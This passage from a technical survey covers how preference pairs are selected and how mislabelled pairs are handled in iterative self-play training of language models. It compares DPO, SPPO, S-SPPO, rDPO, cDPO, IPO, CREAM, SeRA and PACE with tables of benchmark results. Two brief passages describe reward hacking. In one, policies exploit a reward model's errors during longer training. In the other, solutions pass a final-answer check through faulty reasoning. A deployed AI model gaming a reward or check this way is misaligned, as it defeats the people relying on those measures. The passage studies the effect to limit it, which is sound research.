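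| Rejected response, in standard deviations from the mean | Gap | Label accuracy | Relative frequency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 0.35 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1.35 | 83% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| −0.7 | 2.05 | 93% | 0.78 | 1.37 |
| −1.35 | 2.70 | 97% | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| −2.0 | 3.35 | 99% | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| −4.0 | 5.35 | over 99.9% | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

The product peaks when the rejected response is about 0.7 standard deviations below the mean. Other assumptions would move the peak, but it would probably stay in the middle, because label accuracy can't rise above 100% while very bad answers keep getting rarer.

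### Slow learning from a perfectly accurate judge

A correct ranking does not guarantee fast learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study *reward variance*, the variance of the judge's scores over the answers a policy would write to a prompt. If $s(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, and $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy, then

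$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-s(y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are. Scores of 4.01, 4.00, 3.99 and 3.98 rank four answers in the same order as 5, 4, 3 and 2, but their variance is 10,000 times smaller.

Low reward variance slows policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO, because their gradient almost vanishes when all the likely answers get nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance. If the standard deviation of the rewards fell to a ninth, $V$ would fall to 1/81 and this lower bound would rise 4.3-fold. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, they also prove that training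 with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it gives one good answer a far higher reward than all the others.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with a policy-gradient method for six epochs. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality. They trained five other reward models on its rankings, using different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, then put all the reward models on a common scale.

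| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed version of ArmoRM raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. In longer training, the less accurate models' gains levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed,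 as the policy exploited their errors.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several language models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A judge that gives clearly different scores to the first round's answers may therefore give nearly equal scores to the third round's.

The theorem does not carry over directly to DPO, because the DPO loss ignores the size of the score difference. Both sets of four scores above would produce the same pair and the same update. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several samples, and they leave other alignment methods to future work. Low variance is more of a problem for SPPO, because its loss produces almost no change when every estimated win rate is close to one half. It is also a problem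 for a rule that discards pairs below a fixed margin, since few pairs would remain. With plain DPO, nearly equal scores do harm mainly when noise can reverse their order, or when the answers really are about equally good.

### Selecting by the judge's margin and the policy's

The judge's margin is one common basis for selecting pairs. Another is the policy's *implicit margin*, the difference $\hat r$ between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Some researchers keep pairs with a large judge's margin, and others keep pairs with a small implicit margin, on the grounds that the policy has not yet learned to separate them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that these rules often disagree about the same pair. They combine them in a score called *alignment potential*:

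$$M_{AP} = |m| - |\hat r|$$

where $m$ is the judge's margin. The formula comes from the objective behind DPO, in which the best possible policy has an implicit margin equal to the true difference in reward. The difference between $m$ and $\hat r$ therefore estimates how much of the preference the policy still has to learn.

Without the absolute values, the score would be highest where the judge and the policy strongly disagree. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the judge preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. The simple difference is 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the dataset, so the rule would have selected a mislabelled pair. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels of the top-scoring tenth of pairs more often when the rule included absolute values. However,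 the rule also discards pairs in which the judge is right and the policy is badly wrong, which would be among the most useful.

At the start of a round with a reset reference model, DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair, so alignment potential equals the judge's margin. Huang and colleagues therefore take the implicit reward from SimPO, a related method that has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Researchers have to tune a multiplier on this average to set the balance between the implicit margin and the judge's margin.

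Training on the top 40% of existing preference pairs by alignment potential beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate for the two models tested. Huang and colleagues then tried this selection rule in a self-play loop. The policy rewrote 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts into new ones and answered them, and ArmoRM labelled the pairs. The table shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on the original 10,000 pairs alone or with 10,000 more.

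| Model and loss | Original pairs only | Added pairs from other UltraFeedback prompts | Added pairs with the largest judge's margins | Added pairs with the highest alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 29.80% | 42.67% | 39.97% | 42.82% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 28.45% | 35.75% | 41.12% | 43.76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 54.00% | 62.56% | 63.32% | 63.88% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 56.90% | 66.43% | 66.78% | 66.85% |

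Selecting pairs by alignment potential beat selecting them by the judge's margin in every row, by nearly three points on Llama and by less than one on Gemma. But with DPO on Llama, it did no better than using unselected pairs from more UltraFeedback prompts, so most of that gain came from more data. In a separate multi-round experiment with SimPO, Llama's score kept rising and stayed ahead of runs that used UltraFeedback prompts alone.

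*SeRA* uses the opposite rule. In this method, short for Self-Reviewing and Alignment, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, keep the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They reason that neural networks learn clear patterns first and memorise noise later, so a pair that the policy has learned to order confidently probably has a correct label. Before round $t$, the method gives each response the implicit reward

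$$(1-\gamma)\log\frac{p_{t-1}(y)}{p_{t-2}(y)} + \gamma\log\frac{p_{t-2}(y)}{p_{t-3}(y)}$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is the latest policy and $\gamma$ is 0.3. The first logarithm measures how much the latest round of training changed the response's probability, and the second measures the change in the round before. Mixing the two makes the selection depend less on the quirks of any one policy.

The next table applies the rules to four invented pairs. It ignores the difference between the two definitions of implicit reward.

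| Pair | Judge's margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, already learned | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Clear difference, not yet learned | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Judge and policy disagree | 3.0 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| Near tie | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Selecting by alignment potential favors pairs the policy has not yet learned, while SeRA favors pairs it has already learned. SeRA gives up some learnability for label accuracy, which makes more sense when the labels are poor. Consistent with this, SeRA's lead over ordinary DPO and iterative DPO was much larger when Ko and colleagues swapped 20% or 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback than on the original data.

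SeRA also builds new pairs without an outside judge by pairing the policy's own samples that have the highest and lowest implicit rewards. In the main setting, these pairs make up 30% of the training data, and the rest are selected UltraFeedback pairs. After three rounds, with Claude 3 as judge, SeRA beat the starting model on 74.2% of AlpacaEval prompts for TinyLlama 1.1B, compared with 64.5% for iterative DPO. On Mistral 7B its win rate was 86.9%, slightly below iterative DPO's 89.0%, although a version with many more self-generated pairs reached 92.7%. Training only on self-generated pairs worked worse than mixing them with UltraFeedback pairs, so SeRA's results do not show that a policy can select its own data indefinitely without outside labels.

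Different models selected similar sets of UltraFeedback pairs. Each model kept 70% of the dataset, and for any two models, at least 83% of the pairs in their combined selections appeared in both, compared with about 54% for two random selections of that size. The implicit margin therefore seems to reflect something about the pairs themselves, such as how clear the preference is, as well as what a particular policy has learned.

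### How bad the rejected response should be

The standard practice is to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested alternatives by sampling 200 answers per prompt and scoring them with ArmoRM. They kept the best answer, the worst answer, and the answers closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers give 21 possible pairs, and the researchers trained four models separately on each kind of pair.

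They repeated part of the experiment with 400 answers per prompt on Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose length-controlled win rate started at 23.8%.

| Rejected response | Chosen: best of 400 | Chosen: two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
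| One standard deviation above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% | – |

As in the earlier illustration, the middle of the range works best. The policy learned little from pairs of two excellent answers, and rejecting the worst answer lowered scores by 7 to 11 points compared with rejecting a moderately bad one. Rejected answers anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it worked well, so the exact position matters less than avoiding the extremes. Weaker gradients and wrong labels would both make narrow pairs do poorly, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

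Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of the worst answers to saturation. The expected score difference between the best and worst of $n$ samples grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and they argue that the DPO loss flattens out when the difference is large. However, their formula puts the judge's scores into the loss, while DPO uses the policy's implicit rewards, which start out equal for both answers in every pair. Training did reach its lowest loss on the pairs with the widest gaps, so the policy may be able to tell these answers apart without learning much about quality. The worst answers may also be too far off-policy. If scores are normally distributed, about nine in 400 answers are at least two standard deviations below the mean, whereas the worst of 400 is a one-in-400 answer.

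In practice, their rule takes the worst of five random answers as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for the point two standard deviations below the mean, although under a normal distribution it averages only 1.16 below. Performance generally improved as they increased the number of samples for the chosen response from 5 to 200, though it dropped slightly at the top of that range for Llama 3 8B Instruct. When the pair was instead the best and worst of all the samples, the same model's win rate was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20 and 43.0% with 60. Extra samples are therefore more useful for finding good answers than for finding terrible ones. These were single-round experiments, and the best position could shift as the policy's answers become more uniform.

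### Learning from two weak responses

A self-play loop has no source of answers much better than the policy's own, but Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) offer evidence in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that it may not need one. They propose that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, even when neither is better than what it already writes.

The simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially averaged 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the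 two answers, far beyond the better example, which helps when that direction is right. When the chosen answers merely tend to be longer, the same behaviour could produce the runaway lengths seen in some earlier experiments.

In a second test, closer to self-play, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own most likely answers to those of a related 3B model. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. Fine-tuning only on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain from preference training is small, but the model could already write all of the chosen responses.

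The main experiment started with Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning only. The chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with the developers' own preference data, which was made using much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge. Tülu's average still rose to 59.3 when the chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, which scores 45.8 on the same tests, and the rejected ones from a 0.5B model. None of the responses came from Tülu itself, so on-policy data was not essential at this early stage of training.

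Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 combinations to find out how large the difference must be. Performance rose with the average score gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from either the 32B or the 14B model made Tülu worse, despite a positive gap. Training lowered the probability of both responses (the likelihood displacement described earlier), and both were much better than Tülu's own answers.

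The accuracy of individual labels mattered little. Model size alone determined the labels in the main experiment, and only 80.5% of them matched GPT-4o's. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave almost the same result, 62.9 instead of 63.4. Geng and colleagues explain this tolerance with a proof for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The errors of the two source models partly cancel, and in high dimensions the remaining errors usually point in a direction unrelated to the student's own. The student improves if training stops before it fits the remaining errors. A self-rewarding loop may be less protected from label errors, because the policy both writes and labels its pairs.

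### Difficult prompts

Selection can also apply to whole prompts. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's difficulty by averaging the reward of ten sampled answers, where a lower average meant a harder prompt. They divided the UltraFeedback prompts into quarters by difficulty. For each prompt, they sampled five answers, paired the best with the worst, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

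| Model | Start | Hardest quarter | Equal number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Training on hard prompts still raised every model's length-controlled win rate, but by less than training on easier ones. For Tülu and Mistral, adding the hardest quarter to the rest of the data slightly lowered the final score. The difference almost disappeared for Llama 3.1, the strongest of the three, and the researchers conclude that hard prompts mainly exceed the weaker models' capacity.

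Several attempts to make hard prompts useful failed. Tülu scored 34.4% after training on the full dataset in random order and 33.8% when the prompts were ordered from easy to hard. When the chosen answer for each hard prompt was the best of 20 instead of the best of five, Tülu scored 33.6% and 33.2% in two settings. When the chosen answers came from Llama 3 70B, the scores were 34.4% and 26.1%.

Training on the easiest 30% of prompts helped. On AlpacaEval, Tülu reached 38.9%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30%, and Mistral reached 31.4%, compared with 27.9%. Both also did better than when trained on the full dataset. Xiao and colleagues varied the share from 10% to 50% on Tülu, and scores peaked at 30%. Because they tuned the share on AlpacaEval, the gains there may be somewhat inflated. On Arena-Hard, the improvement over the full dataset was smaller, at 1.3 points for Tülu and 1.9 for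 Mistral.

The researchers argue that their failed attempts rule out poor chosen answers as the cause, but wrong labels remain possible because the same reward model picked the best of 20 answers and may misjudge answers to hard prompts. A low average reward can also mean that a prompt is unclear or that the reward model tends to score answers on its subject low, although GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the ranking in more than 85% of cases.

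In this experiment, an easy prompt is one whose answers score well on average. Those answers can still differ enough to give a useful pair, so these results need not conflict with the practice in R-Zero and VisPlay of seeking questions that the solver gets right about half the time. As the policy improves, the easiest prompts will probably be the first to stop producing such differences. A fixed set of easy prompts may therefore work well for one round but poorly by the fourth, which the single-round experiments could not test.

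### More samples and more false positives

For hard mathematics problems, a common solution is to keep sampling until an answer passes a check. The check usually looks only at the final answer, so it can accept a solution that gets the right number by faulty reasoning. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, show why such false positives become more common as the number of samples grows. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the policy solves a problem correctly, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the check accepts a faulty solution. Among accepted solutions, the share of false positives is

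$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ at 5%, false positives make up 5% of accepted solutions when the policy succeeds half the time, and 83% when it succeeds 1% of the time. Drawing more samples per problem doesn't change these shares, but it shifts the training pairs toward harder problems, because a problem yields a pair only if at least one solution passes and another fails. A problem with the 1% success rate yields a pair 11% of the time with two samples and 63% with 16. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, going from two samples to 16 raises the share of false positives among chosen responses from 19% to 35%.

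Rao and colleagues had human experts check accepted solutions, grouped by how many attempts a problem needed to produce both a pass and a fail. The experts judged 28% of the solutions to be false positives when the problem needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. A 32-billion-parameter language model flagged only 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4% in the same groups, so automatic checks can miss many false positives.

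The effect on the trained policy is less clear. With 16 samples per problem, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. With two samples, it was 21.7% after the fourth round, using a third as many pairs. On Qwen3 4B, however, 16 samples did better than two, at 57.8% against 56.7%. When Rao and colleagues limited every method to 5,000 pairs on Llama, accuracy was 21.3% with two samples and 21.4% with 16, so the extra false positives did no measurable harm with that many pairs.

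PACE avoids the long search by taking only two samples. If both fail, it gives the policy its own failed solution and the known answer, and prompts it for a corrected solution. It keeps the correction only if the policy reaches the same answer again from the reasoning alone. The failed solution then becomes the rejected response, so the two responses are similar but differ where the reasoning went wrong. PACE reached 22.2% on Llama and 57.5% on Qwen3 4B, using about a fifth of the compute needed to take 16 samples.

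In another test on Llama, the researchers replaced 20% of the known answers with "0". The policy found a solution matching the false answer for 28.1% of the corrupted problems with 16 samples, compared with 4.3% with two samples and 4.9% with PACE.

| Method, with 20% false answers | Pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples | 3,722 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% |
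| 16 samples | 14,823 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% |
| PACE | 5,317 | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.4% |

Drawing two samples produced the fewest matches with false answers among the three methods, but also the fewest pairs and by far the worst final result. Drawing sixteen samples produced many more errors but better results, at least for four rounds. PACE produced few errors and kept improving, but it requires knowing the answers in advance, and most of its answers were still correct in this test.

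## Training on pairs that may be mislabelled

Selection removes some wrong labels, but when a judge is right only 58% of the time on close pairs, many remain in the training data. How much harm they do depends on the training loss.

Swapping a pair's labels reverses the direction of its DPO gradient. At the start of a round, a wrong label therefore cancels one right label on a similar pair. Once the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the better response with a predicted probability of 0.73, a wrong label produces a gradient 2.7 times as large as a right one. If 20% of labels are wrong and all the pairs train the same preference, the gradients from right and wrong labels balance at a predicted probability of 0.8, where the policy still favours the better response.

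That balance disappears if the policy fits each pair separately, as a large model can. The DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move, so with enough passes over the data the policy learns the wrong labels along with the right ones.

Fitting a wrong label disturbs the policy most when the two responses are nearly identical. To first order, a parameter step changes the difference between their log-probabilities by at most the length of the step times the length of the direction term. If the direction term shrinks to a ninth, the parameters must move nine times as far to produce the same separation. DPO seldom moves them that far in one pass, because it has no target separation and the gradient on such a pair is small. A squared loss with a fixed target multiplies the gradient by the remaining distance to the target, so a large target can cause large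 updates even when two answers differ only in "bus" and "tram".

### Weaker targets for similar responses

SPPO sets a target of this kind for each response. Its loss is the squared difference between the response's log-ratio, $\log(p/q)$, and $1000\,(P - \tfrac12)$, where $P$ is the response's estimated win rate. Wu and colleagues average PairRM's estimates over five sampled answers and count an answer's comparison with itself as one half, so $P$ cannot exceed 0.9 and the target cannot exceed 400. Even a log-ratio of 400 is out of reach. For example, a 300-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of −67, so its log-ratio can rise by at most 67. In practice the target affects the size of the training updates rather than the policy's final log-ratio.

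Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often sets large targets for responses that mean almost the same thing. They used a small text encoder, a network that turns a text into a vector, to measure the similarity between the winner and loser of each pair. Extreme win rates appeared even above a cosine similarity of 0.9, and two other encoders showed the same pattern. Selection may explain part of this, since the winner and loser are the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses. They did not compare PairRM's win rates with a better judge's, so their plots show that PairRM has high confidence on similar pairs, but not how often it is wrong.

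Their method, S-SPPO, pulls the win rate towards one half as the similarity $S$ rises:

$$P_c = \tfrac12 + (1-S)\,(P-\tfrac12)$$

Suppose PairRM estimates that the bus answer has probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 of beating the other four answers. Including 0.50 for the comparison with itself, the average is 0.80 and SPPO's target is 300. If the losing answer has a similarity of 0.9 to the bus answer, $P_c$ is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.53$ and the target falls to 30. At a similarity of 0.4, the target would be 180.

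Chen and colleagues prove that the adjusted win rates of two policies against each other still add up to one, which suggests that SPPO's convergence guarantee also applies to the adjusted preferences. If so, SPPO would converge to the equilibrium for those preferences rather than for PairRM's original ones.

The loss has a second term, $\lambda\, h_w \cdot h_l$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the policy's final hidden vectors for the two responses, scaled to length one. Reducing their dot product pushes the vectors apart, which is meant to stop the policy from representing different answers identically once many targets are close to zero.

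The table compares the two methods over three rounds. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 as judge.

| Test and starting model | SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 | S-SPPO, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral 7B | 24.8, 26.9, 28.5 | 24.3, 28.2, 30.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3 8B | 31.7, 35.2, 38.8 | 31.3, 37.1, 41.0 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | 18.7, 20.4, 23.3 | 21.5, 21.8, 23.9 |
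| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B | 31.0, 30.1, 29.8 | 30.0, 30.6, 31.5 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | 7.21, 7.49, 7.59 | 7.55, 7.55, 7.66 |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | 8.01, 7.97, 7.93 | 8.03, 8.21, 8.22 |

S-SPPO finished ahead on every test, but the evidence that SPPO degrades without it is weaker. SPPO's Arena-Hard score fell by 1.2 points on 500 prompts, which Chen and colleagues call a severe collapse, while its AlpacaEval score rose by seven points over the same rounds. Its MT-Bench score fell by 0.08 points on 80 questions.

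Their ablation on Llama 3 8B used GPT-4 Turbo as judge, which gives higher scores:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.7% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Adjusted targets only | 38.4% | 43.9% | 46.2% |
| Separated representations only | 37.0% | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| Both | 38.2% | 44.8% | 47.5% |

The first row comes from the models that Wu and colleagues released, and the other three from new training runs, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap. Among the new runs, adding the adjusted targets to the separated representations raised the final score by 2.3 points, and adding the separation to the adjusted targets raised it by 1.3. Both gains are close to the sampling error for 805 prompts. The effect of the separation term is also hard to explain, because with $\lambda$ at 1 the term never exceeds 1, whereas the squared error for a target of 30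 starts at 900. Unless the training code rescales the two terms, the separation should hardly affect the update.

An earlier ablation by Wu and colleagues suggests that SPPO tolerates some noise in its targets. They estimated win rates from two answers instead of five, which makes the estimates noisier and lowers the largest possible target from 400 to 250. After three rounds, Mistral's length-controlled win rate was 28.3% with two answers and 28.5% with five.

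### When one digit decides

Responses with similar meanings can differ in quality. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may match word for word until one ends in 42 and the other in 43. If their similarity is 0.98, S-SPPO divides the target by 50, even though the label is unambiguous and the pair isolates the mistake. PACE deliberately creates pairs like this by matching a failed solution with its correction. Conversely, a list and a paragraph may be equally good but have low similarity. S-SPPO then keeps most of the target, even though the label is close to random.

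Chen and colleagues reply that the adjustment changes how strongly a pair pushes the model, never the direction, so the worst outcome is slower learning. They tested the trained models on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. After three rounds, S-SPPO scored 44.2% on Mistral and 78.9% on Llama 3, compared with 44.0% and 78.2% for SPPO. However, the models had trained on general prompts with PairRM as judge, so few of their pairs can have depended on a single digit. The result shows that S-SPPO does not damage existing mathematical ability, but not that it could teach mathematics. Chen and colleagues limit the method to general language tasks and suggest specialised encoders for mathematics and code.

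### Correcting for a known error rate

A different approach leaves each pair's content aside and corrects for the overall share of wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is wrong with the same known probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. Let $L$ be the DPO loss with the labels as given and $L'$ the loss with them swapped. Their loss, called rDPO, is

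$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L - \varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, this is $1.33L - 0.33L'$, and its average equals the true loss. The label is right 80% of the time, and the numerator is then 0.8 times the true loss minus 0.2 times the reversed loss. In the other 20%, the label is wrong and the numerator is 0.8 times the reversed loss minus 0.2 times the true loss. When the two cases are averaged, the reversed losses cancel ($-0.16 + 0.16$), leaving 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.6 of the true loss. Dividing by the denominator, which is also 0.6, gives the full true loss.

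rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to each pair's DPO weight. At an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 20%, the starting weight rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and it stays above 0.33 however well the policy has learned the pair. Training therefore pushes harder on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, and relies on correctly labelled pairs to outnumber them. If the policy can fit each pair separately, the loss has no minimum and the separation between the chosen and rejected responses can grow indefinitely.

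Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, takes the opposite approach. Its loss, $(1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$, subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the weight. Training stops raising the predicted probability once it reaches $1-\varepsilon$, so the policy never becomes more confident than the labels justify.

Correcting for noise doesn't replace the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues show that their guarantee needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as clean data would. As label accuracy falls from 97% to 58% in the running example, this factor rises from 1.1 to 39.

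The correction also becomes inaccurate if the error rate changes between rounds. Let $e$ be the true rate. On average, rDPO then behaves like ordinary DPO on data with an error rate of

$$\frac{e-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 10% in the first round and the true rate later rises to 40%, the remaining error rate is 37.5%, so the correction barely helps. If they assume 40% when the true rate is 10%, the average gradient at the start of the round is four times too large. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, but a self-play loop would have to repeat this every round and would need trustworthy labels for validation each time.

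### IPO's bounded target

IPO needs no estimate of the error rate. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues use, its loss on a pair is

$$\big(\hat r - \tfrac12\big)^2$$

where $\hat r$ is again the difference between the implicit rewards. The push stops at one half and reverses beyond it, so no single label can demand an unlimited separation. If many pairs teach the same lesson and a share $\varepsilon$ of their labels are wrong, the best common value is $\tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)$. It falls from 0.47 to 0.08 as label accuracy falls from 97% to 58%, with no adjustment by the researchers.

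IPO's protection is limited in two ways. It sets the same target for every pair, so it requires as much separation between two near-identical answers as between an excellent answer and nonsense. The bound also applies only within a round. When a training loop resets the reference model, $\hat r$ returns to zero, and a bias that pushed the policy towards longer answers in the first round can push it just as far again in the second.

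Despite the bound, win rates fell in the IPO loops described earlier. S-SPPO keeps a bounded target but makes it depend on the pair.

### CREAM and agreement between successive models

Unlike rDPO, which needs the error rate in advance, *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) estimates how far to trust the labels in each round. The policy writes five answers to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward, measured against the initial model. The researchers used implicit reward instead of a written rubric because models of around seven billion parameters judge poorly with a rubric. The policy from the previous round also ranks the same answers. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that the two models order the same way. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight of them, $C$ is 0.8.

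CREAM averages $C$ over all prompts and trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers with

$$L_{\text{CREAM}} = C\,L + (1-C)\,L'$$

This has the same form as cDPO, with $1-C$ in place of the error rate. The push on each pair is proportional to $C$ minus the predicted probability that the chosen response wins. When $C$ is 0.8, the push starts at 0.3 instead of 0.5 and stops when the predicted probability reaches 0.8. Wang and colleagues' argument concerns close pairs, but they apply the same average to every pair in the round, so close pairs get no more smoothing than clear ones.

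The table shows Llama 3's average accuracy on five tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, along with the consistency rate CREAM measured in each round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |
| Consistency rate $C$ | – | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

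CREAM prevented most of a severe decline. A fixed value of $C$ chosen by search did less well than CREAM on Llama 3, reaching 81.3% after two rounds. On Llama 2, ordinary self-rewarding had fallen to 40.1% by then, while the fixed value reached 50.0% and CREAM 50.5%. Much of the benefit on Llama 2 came from smoothing the labels at all rather than from estimating how much to smooth them.

The first round's consistency rate is odd, because at a rate below one half the loss pushes on average towards the rejected response. The rate was probably low because the two rankings measured different things. The current policy ranked answers by how much their probability had risen since the initial model. The initial model had no predecessor to compare with, so it ranked them by probability alone. The policy still improved in that round, so the labels may have carried little information about which response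 was better.

In later rounds the concern is the opposite, that agreement between successive models may overstate label accuracy. Each policy has just trained on its predecessor's rankings, so the two will tend to agree whether or not they are right. Wang and colleagues found ranking accuracies of no more than 70%, while $C$, the measure of agreement, reached 0.92. CREAM can respond to a changing error rate if the new errors make successive models disagree, but when a bias persists across rounds, the models agree and CREAM treats the mislabelled pairs as reliable.

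Comparing the policy with an outside reward model instead of its predecessor avoids some of these shared errors. On Llama 2, this raised average accuracy after the first round from 48.8% to 50.2%. On Llama 3, it made almost no difference (81.6% compared with 81.7%).

### Flipping labels at a set rate

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong labels by swapping a known share at random. Chowdhury and colleagues did this in a single round of training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs. With 40% of the labels swapped, the average sentiment score after 1,000 steps was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO, 0.82 for IPO and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched the score of DPO trained on clean data. The test favoured rDPO because the errors were random and the researchers had removed every pair whose true scores were close. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that in tests on safety data with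 up to 30% of labels swapped, cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance, but their results still worsened noticeably at the higher rates.

In the most relevant experiment for repeated rounds, *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO for three rounds. The first round used 12,000 human-labelled pairs. In later rounds, the policy wrote new answers and a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. In every round, they swapped each pair's labels with a fixed probability. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answer to that of the model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement.

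| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
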